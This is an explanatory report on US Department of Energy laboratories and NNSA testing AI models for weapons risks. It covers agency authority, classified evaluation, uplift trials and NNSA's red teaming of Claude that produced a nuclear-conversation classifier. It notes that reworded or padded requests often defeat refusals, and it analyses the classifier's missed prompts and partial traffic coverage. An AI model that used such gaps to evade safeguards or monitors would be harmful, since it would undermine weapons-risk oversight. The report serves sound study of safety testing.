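# How US Department of Energy National Laboratories Test AI Models for National Security Risks

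## What the national laboratories are and why AI models are tested there

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, several of which grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Three of them design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Others run supercomputers, study microbes or look for weaknesses in the electric grid. Since at least 2024, the department and its laboratories have also tested commercial AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure. In April 2024, DOE's nuclear weapons agency began testing a model made by the AI company Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

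The arrangement exists because the relevant expertise is split between AI companies and the government. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that technical knowledge of advanced AI remains concentrated in a handful of companies, and that the private sector lacks national security expertise. A company can hire some of the expertise it lacks for most kinds of misuse, but legal restrictions hinder this for nuclear weapons.

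### The laboratories and their contractors

Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* defines an FFRDC as a facility that the federal government pays for and a private body operates, to serve a long-term research need that the government's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot meet effectively. The operator may be a university, another nonprofit or a company. The seventeenth, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, is both owned and operated by the government, according to the laboratory directors' council's list (NLDC, 2021).

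DOE runs nearly all its FFRDCs through management and operating contracts. According to the Department of Energy's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and keeps control over security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles the daily work. The department defends the model mainly as a way to recruit leading scientists who would probably not work for a government laboratory. The department can also replace a contractor without breaking up the laboratory. Contractors' fees average less than 3.5 percent of annual operating costs. The contracts can last a long time. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2025) lists one for the National Renewable Energy Laboratory that dates from 2008 and runs to September 2028.

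The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) lists "mission creep" and contracts awarded without competition among the issues this arrangement raises for Congress. Under the arrangement, a scientist who tests an AI model at Los Alamos normally works for the laboratory's contractor, Triad National Security, LLC, on tasks that a federal agency has set.

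Each laboratory answers to a program office inside the department. Ten of the 17 belong to the Office of Science, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. The three weapons laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that keeps the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosives. Sandia, with its main sites in the same two states, engineers the rest of the weapon. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that the laboratories' partnerships with AI companies give attackers more targets, because sensitive data moves among more organizations, some with weaker security than others.

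Three other laboratories matter for AI testing. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, runs the Frontier supercomputer and has a group that works on defending AI systems against attack. Argonne, in Illinois, has programs across many sciences and runs the Aurora supercomputer. Pacific Northwest, in Washington State, also has a group that works on securing AI systems.

### Restricted Data and the problem of checking an answer

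Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nuclear weapons information falls into a category called Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until DOE's director of classification rules on it, whereas most other US government secrets become classified only when an official decides they should be.

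This doctrine is usually called "born secret." Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that it applies regardless of who wrote the information or how they obtained it. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Three years later the magazine *The Progressive* prepared to print an article on the hydrogen bomb that the writer Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public material. The government accepted that the science was in the public domain but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." A federal judge blocked publication with a preliminary injunction.

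Much as Morland did, a language model joins scattered public facts into a connected explanation. Zhang and Henderson, of Princeton, conclude that a model whose output contained instructions for a bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, though they acknowledge that the *Progressive* ruling does not bind other courts. Under the regulation, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that someone produced without a government contract, and the decision must be in writing, with a public notice. Even so, the rules apply to any person or company that generates information that could turn out to be Restricted Data. They would cover an AI company whose own testers got a good weapon design out of a model.

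Much nuclear knowledge is unclassified, but a subject that a curious student might raise with a chatbot can include both open and secret information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are presumed to be unclassified, but details of the critical steps are presumed to be Restricted Data. The properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure are unclassified, but how materials behave under the conditions of a nuclear explosion is presumed to be secret if that knowledge is useful mainly for weapons.

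Suppose a model answers a question about weapon design with a specific figure. Models can be confidently wrong, so the company needs to know whether the figure is right. A correct figure may remove a real obstacle for someone trying to build a bomb, while a wrong one may waste their effort. But the information needed to check it is Restricted Data, which the company cannot lawfully keep on its ordinary systems or show to staff who lack security clearances.

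The company also cannot ask a cleared expert for an informal opinion. A person with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, or on whether it is classified, because a comment can do more damage than the original publication. That rule concerns published material, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's answers. An expert who tells a company that an answer is correct has revealed the secret. Saying that an answer is incorrect also reveals something, since it narrows the possibilities, and a detailed scorecard would reveal information in the same way.

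DOE and Anthropic dealt with this by moving the test to a secure environment, where, Anthropic reports, NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous answers from Claude models. NNSA then gave the company a list of warning signs in nuclear conversations. The list was written at a classification level that let Anthropic's team use it to build defenses, while NNSA kept the underlying information classified.

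Developers face a milder version of the same problem in biology and chemistry, which have no equivalent of Restricted Data and whose underlying science is mostly in textbooks. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft set of voluntary guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that information about how a model might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon may be closely guarded, and that developers may have no access to people who can judge it. The institute, then the Commerce Department's AI testing center, has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards agency.

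### What a test can ask

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An *evaluation* is a planned test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. *Safeguards* are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its conversations. In *red teaming*, experts act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from the model. *Uplift* is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than without it. The comparison is essential because a model that only repeats information found in any library may seem alarming without adding to the danger.

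A tester can use these tools to test what information the model can produce, how much it helps a person, and whether its safeguards hold. Researchers have different methods for each question. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes automated tests, in which the model answers multiple-choice or open questions or works through a multi-step task, and human uplift trials, which compare a group with the model to a group without it. Expert red teaming can help answer all three questions, depending on what the experts try to do.

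A test result can mislead when it is used to answer a different question from the one tested. A model that refuses every question on a virology exam scores zero, regardless of how many it could have answered. For this reason, when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological risk in 2026, it ran much of the testing on an earlier version with the safeguards against harmful requests removed. The safeguards need a separate test, which a low score on dangerous knowledge cannot replace. In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute called safeguards "often brittle" because a model trained to decline a harmful request would often comply once an adversary reworded it or added some text. Companies have since added more safeguards, and Anthropic now lists real-time filters, restrictions on who may bypass them, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws.

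The gap between a model's knowledge and the help it gives people is easiest to see in a harmless experiment. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology. The participants had to insert a ring of DNA into the bacterium *E. coli* so that it would make proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model, and the other five had only the internet. The work took three days, each stage depended on the one before, and the product was checked with a mass spectrometer.

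On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. So most novices could complete the procedure with a search engine and a second try, and in such cases even a model with perfect knowledge of the procedure can add little. Volunteers also had trouble using the models' answers in the lab. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Users of o1 complained that its answers were so long that reading them slowed the work.

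The study did not test the model's safeguards. Making proinsulin is harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse, and the results don't show how it would have responded if asked for the same steps with a dangerous organism. The results are also a poor guide to the size of uplift, because ten people are too few for a statistically significant result, experts helped participants who got stuck, and o1 is now an old model. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the work as a pilot and doubt that studies of this kind should aim for statistical significance. They would rather record in detail where and how people get stuck. How best to measure uplift is still an open question, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on CAISSI's draft practices for doing so.

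### What the laboratories add

A company can do a good deal of testing without a national laboratory. Amazon hired a private firm, Nemesys Insights, to test its Nova models for radiological and nuclear risk (Amazon, 2025). The firm began with red teaming on how people outside any government might acquire or use illicit nuclear or radiological material, then ran prompt-and-response tests and uplift studies. Work like this covers parts of the problem that involve planning and access to materials, but a tester cannot determine from open sources whether a model's account of a weapon's design is correct.

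A civilian standards body has the same difficulty. NIST's March 2026 summary of its testing center's work lists cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, but not nuclear weapons (NIST, 2026). DOE leads the US government's testing of AI models for nuclear weapons risks through NNSA, according to the Department of Energy's *AI* page on national security. This division fits the secrecy rules, because grading the answers requires people with both a clearance and a working knowledge of weapons.

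The laboratories also cover many scientific fields. Helena Fu, then head of DOE's office for emerging technologies, told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources at the hearing *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025) that the department had a scientific workforce of 40,000 and was the leading generator of classified and unclassified scientific data. She was promoting a large new AI program at the time, and very few of those 40,000 people work on testing models. Still, testers can find specialists in both toxins and power plant control systems within the same network.

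For biology, the scarce resource is often an equipped laboratory. The proinsulin trial needed one, along with staff to watch the novices for safety and a review board to approve research on human subjects. Few software companies have all three. Even with these resources, testers have to choose harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, because a realistic rehearsal of a biological attack would itself be dangerous.

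Secure computers matter most when testing models for nuclear risks. If a tester's question contains Restricted Data, the question is classified, and the model's reply may be too. The model therefore has to run on a machine approved to hold such material. Commercial models can run on these machines. NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's reasoning models for national security research. The sensitivity of the testing also limits what is published. In November 2024, Anthropic disclosed its pilot with NNSA but withheld the findings for this reason.

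## Which agency tests what, and under what authority

As of December 2026, three agencies have the main roles in testing AI models for national security risks. NNSA leads testing for nuclear and radiological weapons risks. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, leads the unclassified tests for other risks, mainly biological, chemical and cyber. The National Security Agency (NSA) is a military intelligence agency that specializes in communications and codes. Its director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to fall under a new scheme for early government access.

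These roles come mostly from presidential directives and agreements between departments, which a later president or secretary can withdraw. President Trump has withdrawn two directives that gave DOE its role, so that role must now be based on other documents.

### The two withdrawn directives

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed DOE to build tools for evaluating AI models. It also directed NIST to work with DOE to provide testbeds, which are controlled computing environments for testing models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

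In October 2024, Biden gave DOE a second, more specific instruction in NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI. Such memoranda are presidential directives to agencies on defense, intelligence and related matters. According to DOE's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), the memorandum put NNSA in charge of testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole US government. For chemical, biological and other threats, DOE had the lesser task of coordinating assessments among agencies. It also had to supply expertise, infrastructure and facilities for testing.

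On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security that rescinds Biden's NSM-25, as FedScoop's *Trump issues a new AI national security memo* reported. NSM-25 can therefore no longer serve as the authority for NNSA's nuclear role. The addressees of the new memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), include the Secretary of Energy but not the Secretary of Commerce, who was an addressee of Biden's. This does not settle whether NNSA keeps the nuclear role, because a list of addressees shows who receives instructions but little about who leads.

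### The agreement between Energy and Commerce

DOE had the lead on nuclear and radiological evaluations, both classified and unclassified, before NSM-25. It received that role under its *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Commerce Department, which took effect in August 2024. In the agreement, DOE includes NNSA.

The agreement cites Executive Order 14110 as background but takes its legal authority from statutes, including the Department of Energy Organization Act. It therefore did not lapse when Trump revoked the order. It runs for five years, to August 2029, unless both departments agree to end it or one withdraws with at least 30 days' notice.

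The agreement has two weaknesses as a basis for NNSA's lead role on nuclear risks. It is not legally binding and transfers no money, so each department pays for its own testing from its existing funds. It also covers only two departments, whereas NSM-25 made NNSA the lead for the whole government. Nothing in the agreement requires the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies to defer to NNSA. In practice, the secrecy rules probably protect NNSA's position better than either document.

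Under the agreement, DOE is to "perform" classified and unclassified evaluations for biological and chemical threats before and after a model's release, but Commerce leads the unclassified ones. Commerce also leads unclassified evaluations for cyber threats, autonomy (a model's ability to act on its own) and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Neither department leads classified biological and chemical testing. Commerce staff can learn the results of DOE's classified tests if they have a clearance and a need to know.

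Commerce also negotiates with AI companies on behalf of both departments for access to their models, so a laboratory that wants to test a new model would normally get it through Commerce. However, the agreement leaves each department free to work with other organizations, and NNSA had started testing Anthropic's model four months before the agreement took effect.

In return, DOE mainly contributes computing. It agreed to tell Commerce which testbeds are available, including its large supercomputers and classified cloud systems, and to make its best effort to meet requests for time on them. It also agreed to write guidance on managing AI risks in the fields its laboratories know best, such as scientific uses of AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons threats.

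### The TRAINS Taskforce

On November 20, 2024, three months after the agreement took effect, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brought more agencies into the work. The institute chaired the taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; DOE and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the National Institutes of Health.

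The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten laboratories, including all three weapons laboratories. The other seven are Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. Taskforce members were to develop new evaluation methods together and conduct joint risk assessments and red teaming. This work was to cover nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

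The taskforce gives laboratory scientists a regular way to influence tests that Commerce leads. For example, a chemist at Pacific Northwest could help design questions for an unclassified chemical test without DOE taking over the test. But NIST's description of the taskforce includes no power to obtain a model or delay a release.

TRAINS was still active in the spring of 2026. In a note added to the announcement on May 4, NIST said that more than ten agencies were taking part, and a day later the center said that evaluators from across the government regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. Both statements came a month before Trump rescinded NSM-25, which TRAINS was meant to help carry out. Neither lists the laboratories currently taking part, so it is less certain that all ten still do.

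### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Explaining the change in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

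The center dropped "safety" from its name but still tests models for national security risks. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and to lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The list omits nuclear weapons, which fits DOE's lead in that area. It also omits autonomy and loss of control, which the 2024 agreement had assigned to Commerce, although "such as" allows for other risks.

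Lutnick also gave the center work more closely related to international competition. It compares American AI systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign models, and represents US interests against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. In 2026, for example, it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

In July 2025, a month after the reorganization, Trump issued America's AI Action Plan. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as a policy agenda of nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in international diplomacy and security. A policy agenda does not itself give an agency new legal powers, but this one affected the testing program because the center renegotiated its existing agreements with AI companies to reflect the plan and Lutnick's instructions.

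The center's current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, almost certainly follows from an order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump has called the new term "much more accurate." The order applies to all executive departments and agencies, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), though some still write "AI." NIST adopted the new term quickly, and its web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), carries an update dated September 30.

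The remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matches Lutnick's 2025 version almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI," and still includes coordinating with DOE on evaluations. The name can mislead because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, while CAISSI tests the same commercial models as before.

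A change in who runs the center may matter more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the center about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If the move goes ahead, Commerce will remain DOE's partner in the 2024 agreement, but some of the people DOE deals with will answer to the White House.

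### Executive Order 14409 and covered models

Cyber risk now has its own scheme. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the administration's new policy to that announcement. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2.

Much of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is about defending computer systems. For instance, it requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Section 3, which covers testing, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers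 to give the government access.

The NSA director decides whether a model has reached the threshold to be a *covered frontier model*, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials. Since the measurements are classified, developers and the public have no published standard to check a decision against. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the order lets the director both set and apply the standard, and criticizes this concentration of authority.

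The order does not mention DOE. Commerce has a small part, since the drafters had to consult it through NIST. They could also involve DOE under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate." Leaving DOE out of the core group makes some sense for a test of hacking ability, which is close to the NSA's own work. But the order also provides for giving covered models to local utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure to use for defense, and several DOE laboratories have long experience with the power grid.

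The scheme also reaches fewer models because it focuses on cyber capability. A model could fall below the cyber threshold and still give useful help with a pathogen. The order would not make it a covered model, so the government would have to rely on CAISI's ordinary agreements to test it before release.

The White House completed the framework by its deadline in early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), which describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. Reuters reports that CAISI has a role in the framework. The White House kept the document secret, and it was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. The order is therefore the best public guide to how the scheme works, although the framework may add conditions or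 give DOE a part that the order does not mention.

### Who leads on each risk

The table combines the 2024 agreement, CAISSI's current remit, the stated subjects of TRAINS and Order 14409.

| Risk | Lead on unclassified tests | Lead on classified tests | Part of DOE and its laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE, through NNSA | DOE, through NNSA | Lead all evaluations |
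| Biological and chemical | CAISSI | None named | Carry out classified and unclassified evaluations |
| Cyber | CAISSI | NSA director decides which models are covered | None named in Order 14409; can contribute through TRAINS |
| Critical infrastructure | CAISSI, under its general remit for national security | None named | Can contribute through TRAINS |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Commerce, under the 2024 agreement; not named in CAISSI's remit | None named | None named |

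The nuclear row is the only one in which a single department leads both kinds of test. For biology and chemistry, dividing the tests between departments could leave gaps. For example, an unclassified CAISI test might suggest that a model can help with a step in making a chemical weapon, when only classified information can show how useful that help would be. DOE can run the follow-up test, but the agreement does not require it to, and a budget cut at either department could stop the work.

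### How a model reaches a government tester

A company normally begins with a voluntary agreement with CAISI, the government's main point of contact for testing commercial models. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first two partners. The center announced their agreements in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

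On May 5, 2026, the center also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for evaluations before a model's public release, assessments afterward and joint research. By that date the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST does not break this figure down by risk, so it does not show how many involved a DOE laboratory.

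The company and the government also have to agree on how officials will protect the model. For covered models, Order 14409 calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity, precautions against leaks or theft by insiders, and protection of the developer's intellectual property. It also allows limits on how officials use the model and what they disclose.

Under the DOE-Commerce agreement, officials mark sensitive information before they share it. If the information is proprietary, the two departments' coordinators and lawyers negotiate any further agreement needed to protect it. A company's agreement with CAISI may therefore not be enough to let a Los Alamos scientist see everything CAISI has.

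The company then supplies the model. NIST says that developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that testers sometimes have only the public version, whose refusals can hide its capabilities.

CAISI leads the unclassified tests, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. DOE leads nuclear tests. Commerce is supposed to go through DOE's program offices to work with the laboratories, and laboratory staff take part at the direction of DOE or NNSA, within the terms of their employers' contracts. CAISI therefore cannot hire a laboratory's weapons designers directly. The company agreements support testing in classified environments, which removes one obstacle to nuclear work.

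After testing, the government can share its findings with the developer, as far as secrecy allows, and the developer decides what to change. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

Order 14409 adds another route for models that may be strong at hacking. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners." The developer and the government together choose these organizations, which get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

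The 30 days are a maximum, and they come before the release to trusted partners, so the government may have seen a model well over a month before the general public gets it. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order doesn't restrict the access to cyber tests, so in principle NNSA could use the same period for nuclear tests if the terms with the developer allowed it. A month would be short for nuclear tests, though, because NNSA staff spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models.

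Section 3 of the order states that it does not authorize a compulsory licensing or clearance system, so a company can decline to take part, but the government can apply pressure in other ways. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of public use, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that considers the framework "voluntary" in name only. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad launch.

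Export controls are a separate legal power from the testing scheme, and OpenAI agreed to the limits on its launch. Still, a company deciding whether to submit a model to CAISSI has to consider that the center belongs to the department that imposed the controls on Anthropic.

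## Testing models for nuclear and radiological knowledge

The October 2024 memorandum that put NNSA in charge of testing AI models for nuclear risks also gave it 120 days, until late February 2025, to seek to develop a quick and systematic way of measuring models' "capacity to generate or exacerbate nuclear and radiological risks." President Trump ended that obligation when he rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, but its specifications for the testing system are still a useful list of what a permanent nuclear testing service would need.

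Nuclear and radiological risks require somewhat different tests. A nuclear weapon depends on a chain reaction, and much of its design is secret, whereas a radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, only scatters radioactive material and involves far fewer design secrets. For a dirty bomb, testers mostly need to find out whether a model helps someone plan an attack and obtain the material. A private firm can study this, as one did for Amazon. For a nuclear weapon, testers also need to know whether the model's technical answers are correct.

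### The testing system in the 2024 memorandum

The memorandum called for infrastructure that could run both classified and unclassified tests. Unclassified tests are cheaper, and NNSA can share the results with a developer. Classified tests could draw on Restricted Data and on intelligence about who is seeking weapons, so testers could ask the model about the obstacles those people face.

NNSA has done classified testing in some form. In November 2024, Anthropic told Axios that NNSA was testing Claude in a top secret environment, which the company believed was a first for a frontier model. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up a cloud system with Amazon Web Services for Secret and Restricted Data. The agency presented the system as a milestone in modernizing its computing, so model testing is at most one of the system's uses.

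NNSA was also to create automated evaluations, which testers can rerun on each new model, and update them regularly. Human testers cannot keep pace with new models in the same way. NNSA's staff spent a year on Claude models, whereas in September 2026 Anthropic published safety reports on two releases three weeks apart. Automation is harder in the nuclear field because the answer key may be secret. Anthropic's accounts of its work with NNSA describe human testers but no automated evaluations, so automation is the part of the system with the least evidence behind it.

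Another requirement was an interface for human red teaming. Weapons specialists may not be programmers, and a good interface would let them question a model, mark worrying answers and keep a record at the right classification level. NNSA's testers must have had some way to question Claude, but it is less clear whether they have a common interface that works with any company's model, which would save them from starting again with each one.

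The last requirement was "technical and legal tooling" for moving the government's own models, open-weight models and proprietary models into the government's test facilities quickly and securely. Open-weight models are simple to move because anyone can download the trained parameters and copy them to a classified machine. A proprietary model is its developer's most valuable asset, so the developer needs to know who can access it, whether the government may keep a copy, and what happens to the test records. The developer also can't expect to get those records back if they contain Restricted Data.

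Anthropic handled the technical side by using its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. CAISI's agreements with companies help with the legal side because they support testing in classified environments. Neither is a standing procedure for getting any new model to NNSA within days. The memorandum described a permanent service, but most of the public evidence is about one long project with one company.

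### NNSA's red teaming of Claude

The project began in April 2024, six months before the memorandum, and was due to run through February 2025. NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that June. The agency's testers checked whether people could misuse the models, for example to develop weapons. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official who spoke publicly about the pilot, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, so the work belonged to the part of the agency that tries to stop others from getting weapons.

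Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests, but it did not publish the findings. When it described the project at length in August 2025, it gave figures for how well a new filter recognized suspicious conversations but none for the Claude models' nuclear knowledge.

Even if NNSA released the findings now, they would be out of date, because both models are more than two years old and Anthropic has since released much more capable ones. A reassuring result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be weak evidence that Claude Mythos 5.1 is safe, though an alarming result would be a reason to test later Claude models urgently.

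NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators and some example prompts. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used them to build a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear conversations into harmful and harmless ones. NNSA later checked the classifier's results.

### How secret knowledge became a filter

The indicators are meant to distinguish possible weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA has not published them, but as a hypothetical example, a question about how to get specific equipment past nuclear export controls would be a cause for concern, while a question about how those controls work would probably come from a student or a journalist. Anthropic can train a classifier to distinguish the two without knowing what the equipment does inside a weapon.

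The project avoided the problem of grading technical answers by judging whether conversations were suspicious. Grading an answer can require secret knowledge, but recognizing a suspicious conversation often requires only knowing which subjects and combinations of subjects are worrying. A list of those subjects can still reveal what the government considers important, so NNSA had to write the indicators in terms general enough for uncleared staff to read and specific enough to be useful.

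NNSA and Anthropic then had to test the classifier, but Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and NNSA could not share the classified reasons behind a label. They used synthetic data, meaning conversations invented for the test. Anthropic generated hundreds of harmful and harmless test cases from NNSA's example prompts, each with an expected label. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts confirmed that the scores matched the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response to their comments and repeated the cycle. The company found the technical work easier than dealing with the differences between a national security agency and a private firm.

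FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. According to Anthropic, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, labeled the other 5.2 percent as harmless, and raised no false alarms on the harmless prompts. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the missed prompts as harmless conversations flagged as harmful, and later corrected the mistake.

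Anthropic does not say how many of the prompts were harmless, but its percentages are enough to estimate the number. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2 percent of harmful prompts it missed, and these made up 3.8 percent of all prompts. Harmful prompts were therefore about 73 percent of the total (3.8 / 5.2). In a test of 300 prompts, that is about 80 harmless prompts and 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11.

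With only 220 harmful prompts, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 91 to 97 percent. A more serious limitation is that Anthropic built both the prompts and the classifier from NNSA's material, so the test mainly shows that the classifier learned what NNSA had pointed out. If NNSA overlooked a route to a weapon, neither the classifier nor the test would cover it. The scores may also be too high if Anthropic reused prompts from one round of adjustments to the next, and its account doesn't make clear whether it did.

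### What a test without false alarms can prove

Anthropic took the absence of false alarms as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But a few dozen prompts are too few to rule out a fairly high rate of false alarms in use.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless conversations. The chance that it flags none of *n* independent harmless prompts is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

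(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of a clean test would be less than one in 20.

With 80 harmless prompts, the upper bound is 3/80, or 3.75 percent. Across a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, a rate that high would produce 37,500 false alarms. The table shows how the bound shrinks with a larger test.

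| Harmless test prompts, none flagged | Upper bound on the false alarm rate | False alarms allowed per million harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.75% | 37,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The real rate could be far lower than this worst-case bound, which applies only to conversations like those in the test. A request for a soup recipe is much less likely to trigger a nuclear classifier than a question about reactor fuel, so the million conversations in the table are a small part of all the traffic on a popular chatbot.

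Even so, the false alarm rate largely determines whether the classifier is useful, because real attempts to develop a weapon must be very rare. If 100 out of a million nuclear conversations were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. If its false alarm rate were at the upper bound for 80 prompts, it would also raise nearly 400 false alarms for each real case, and a reviewer would spend almost all their time on students and engineers. At the upper bound for 30,000 prompts, about half the alarms would be real. Generating 30,000 synthetic prompts is not especially hard for an AI company, but having NNSA's experts confirm the labels would take much longer.

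### Results on real conversations

Anthropic was already using the classifier when it announced it, as an experimental addition to its safeguards. The classifier monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic, which Anthropic has not disclosed. It could not detect harmful conversations outside that percentage, however accurate it was, though Anthropic's other safeguards may have caught some of them.

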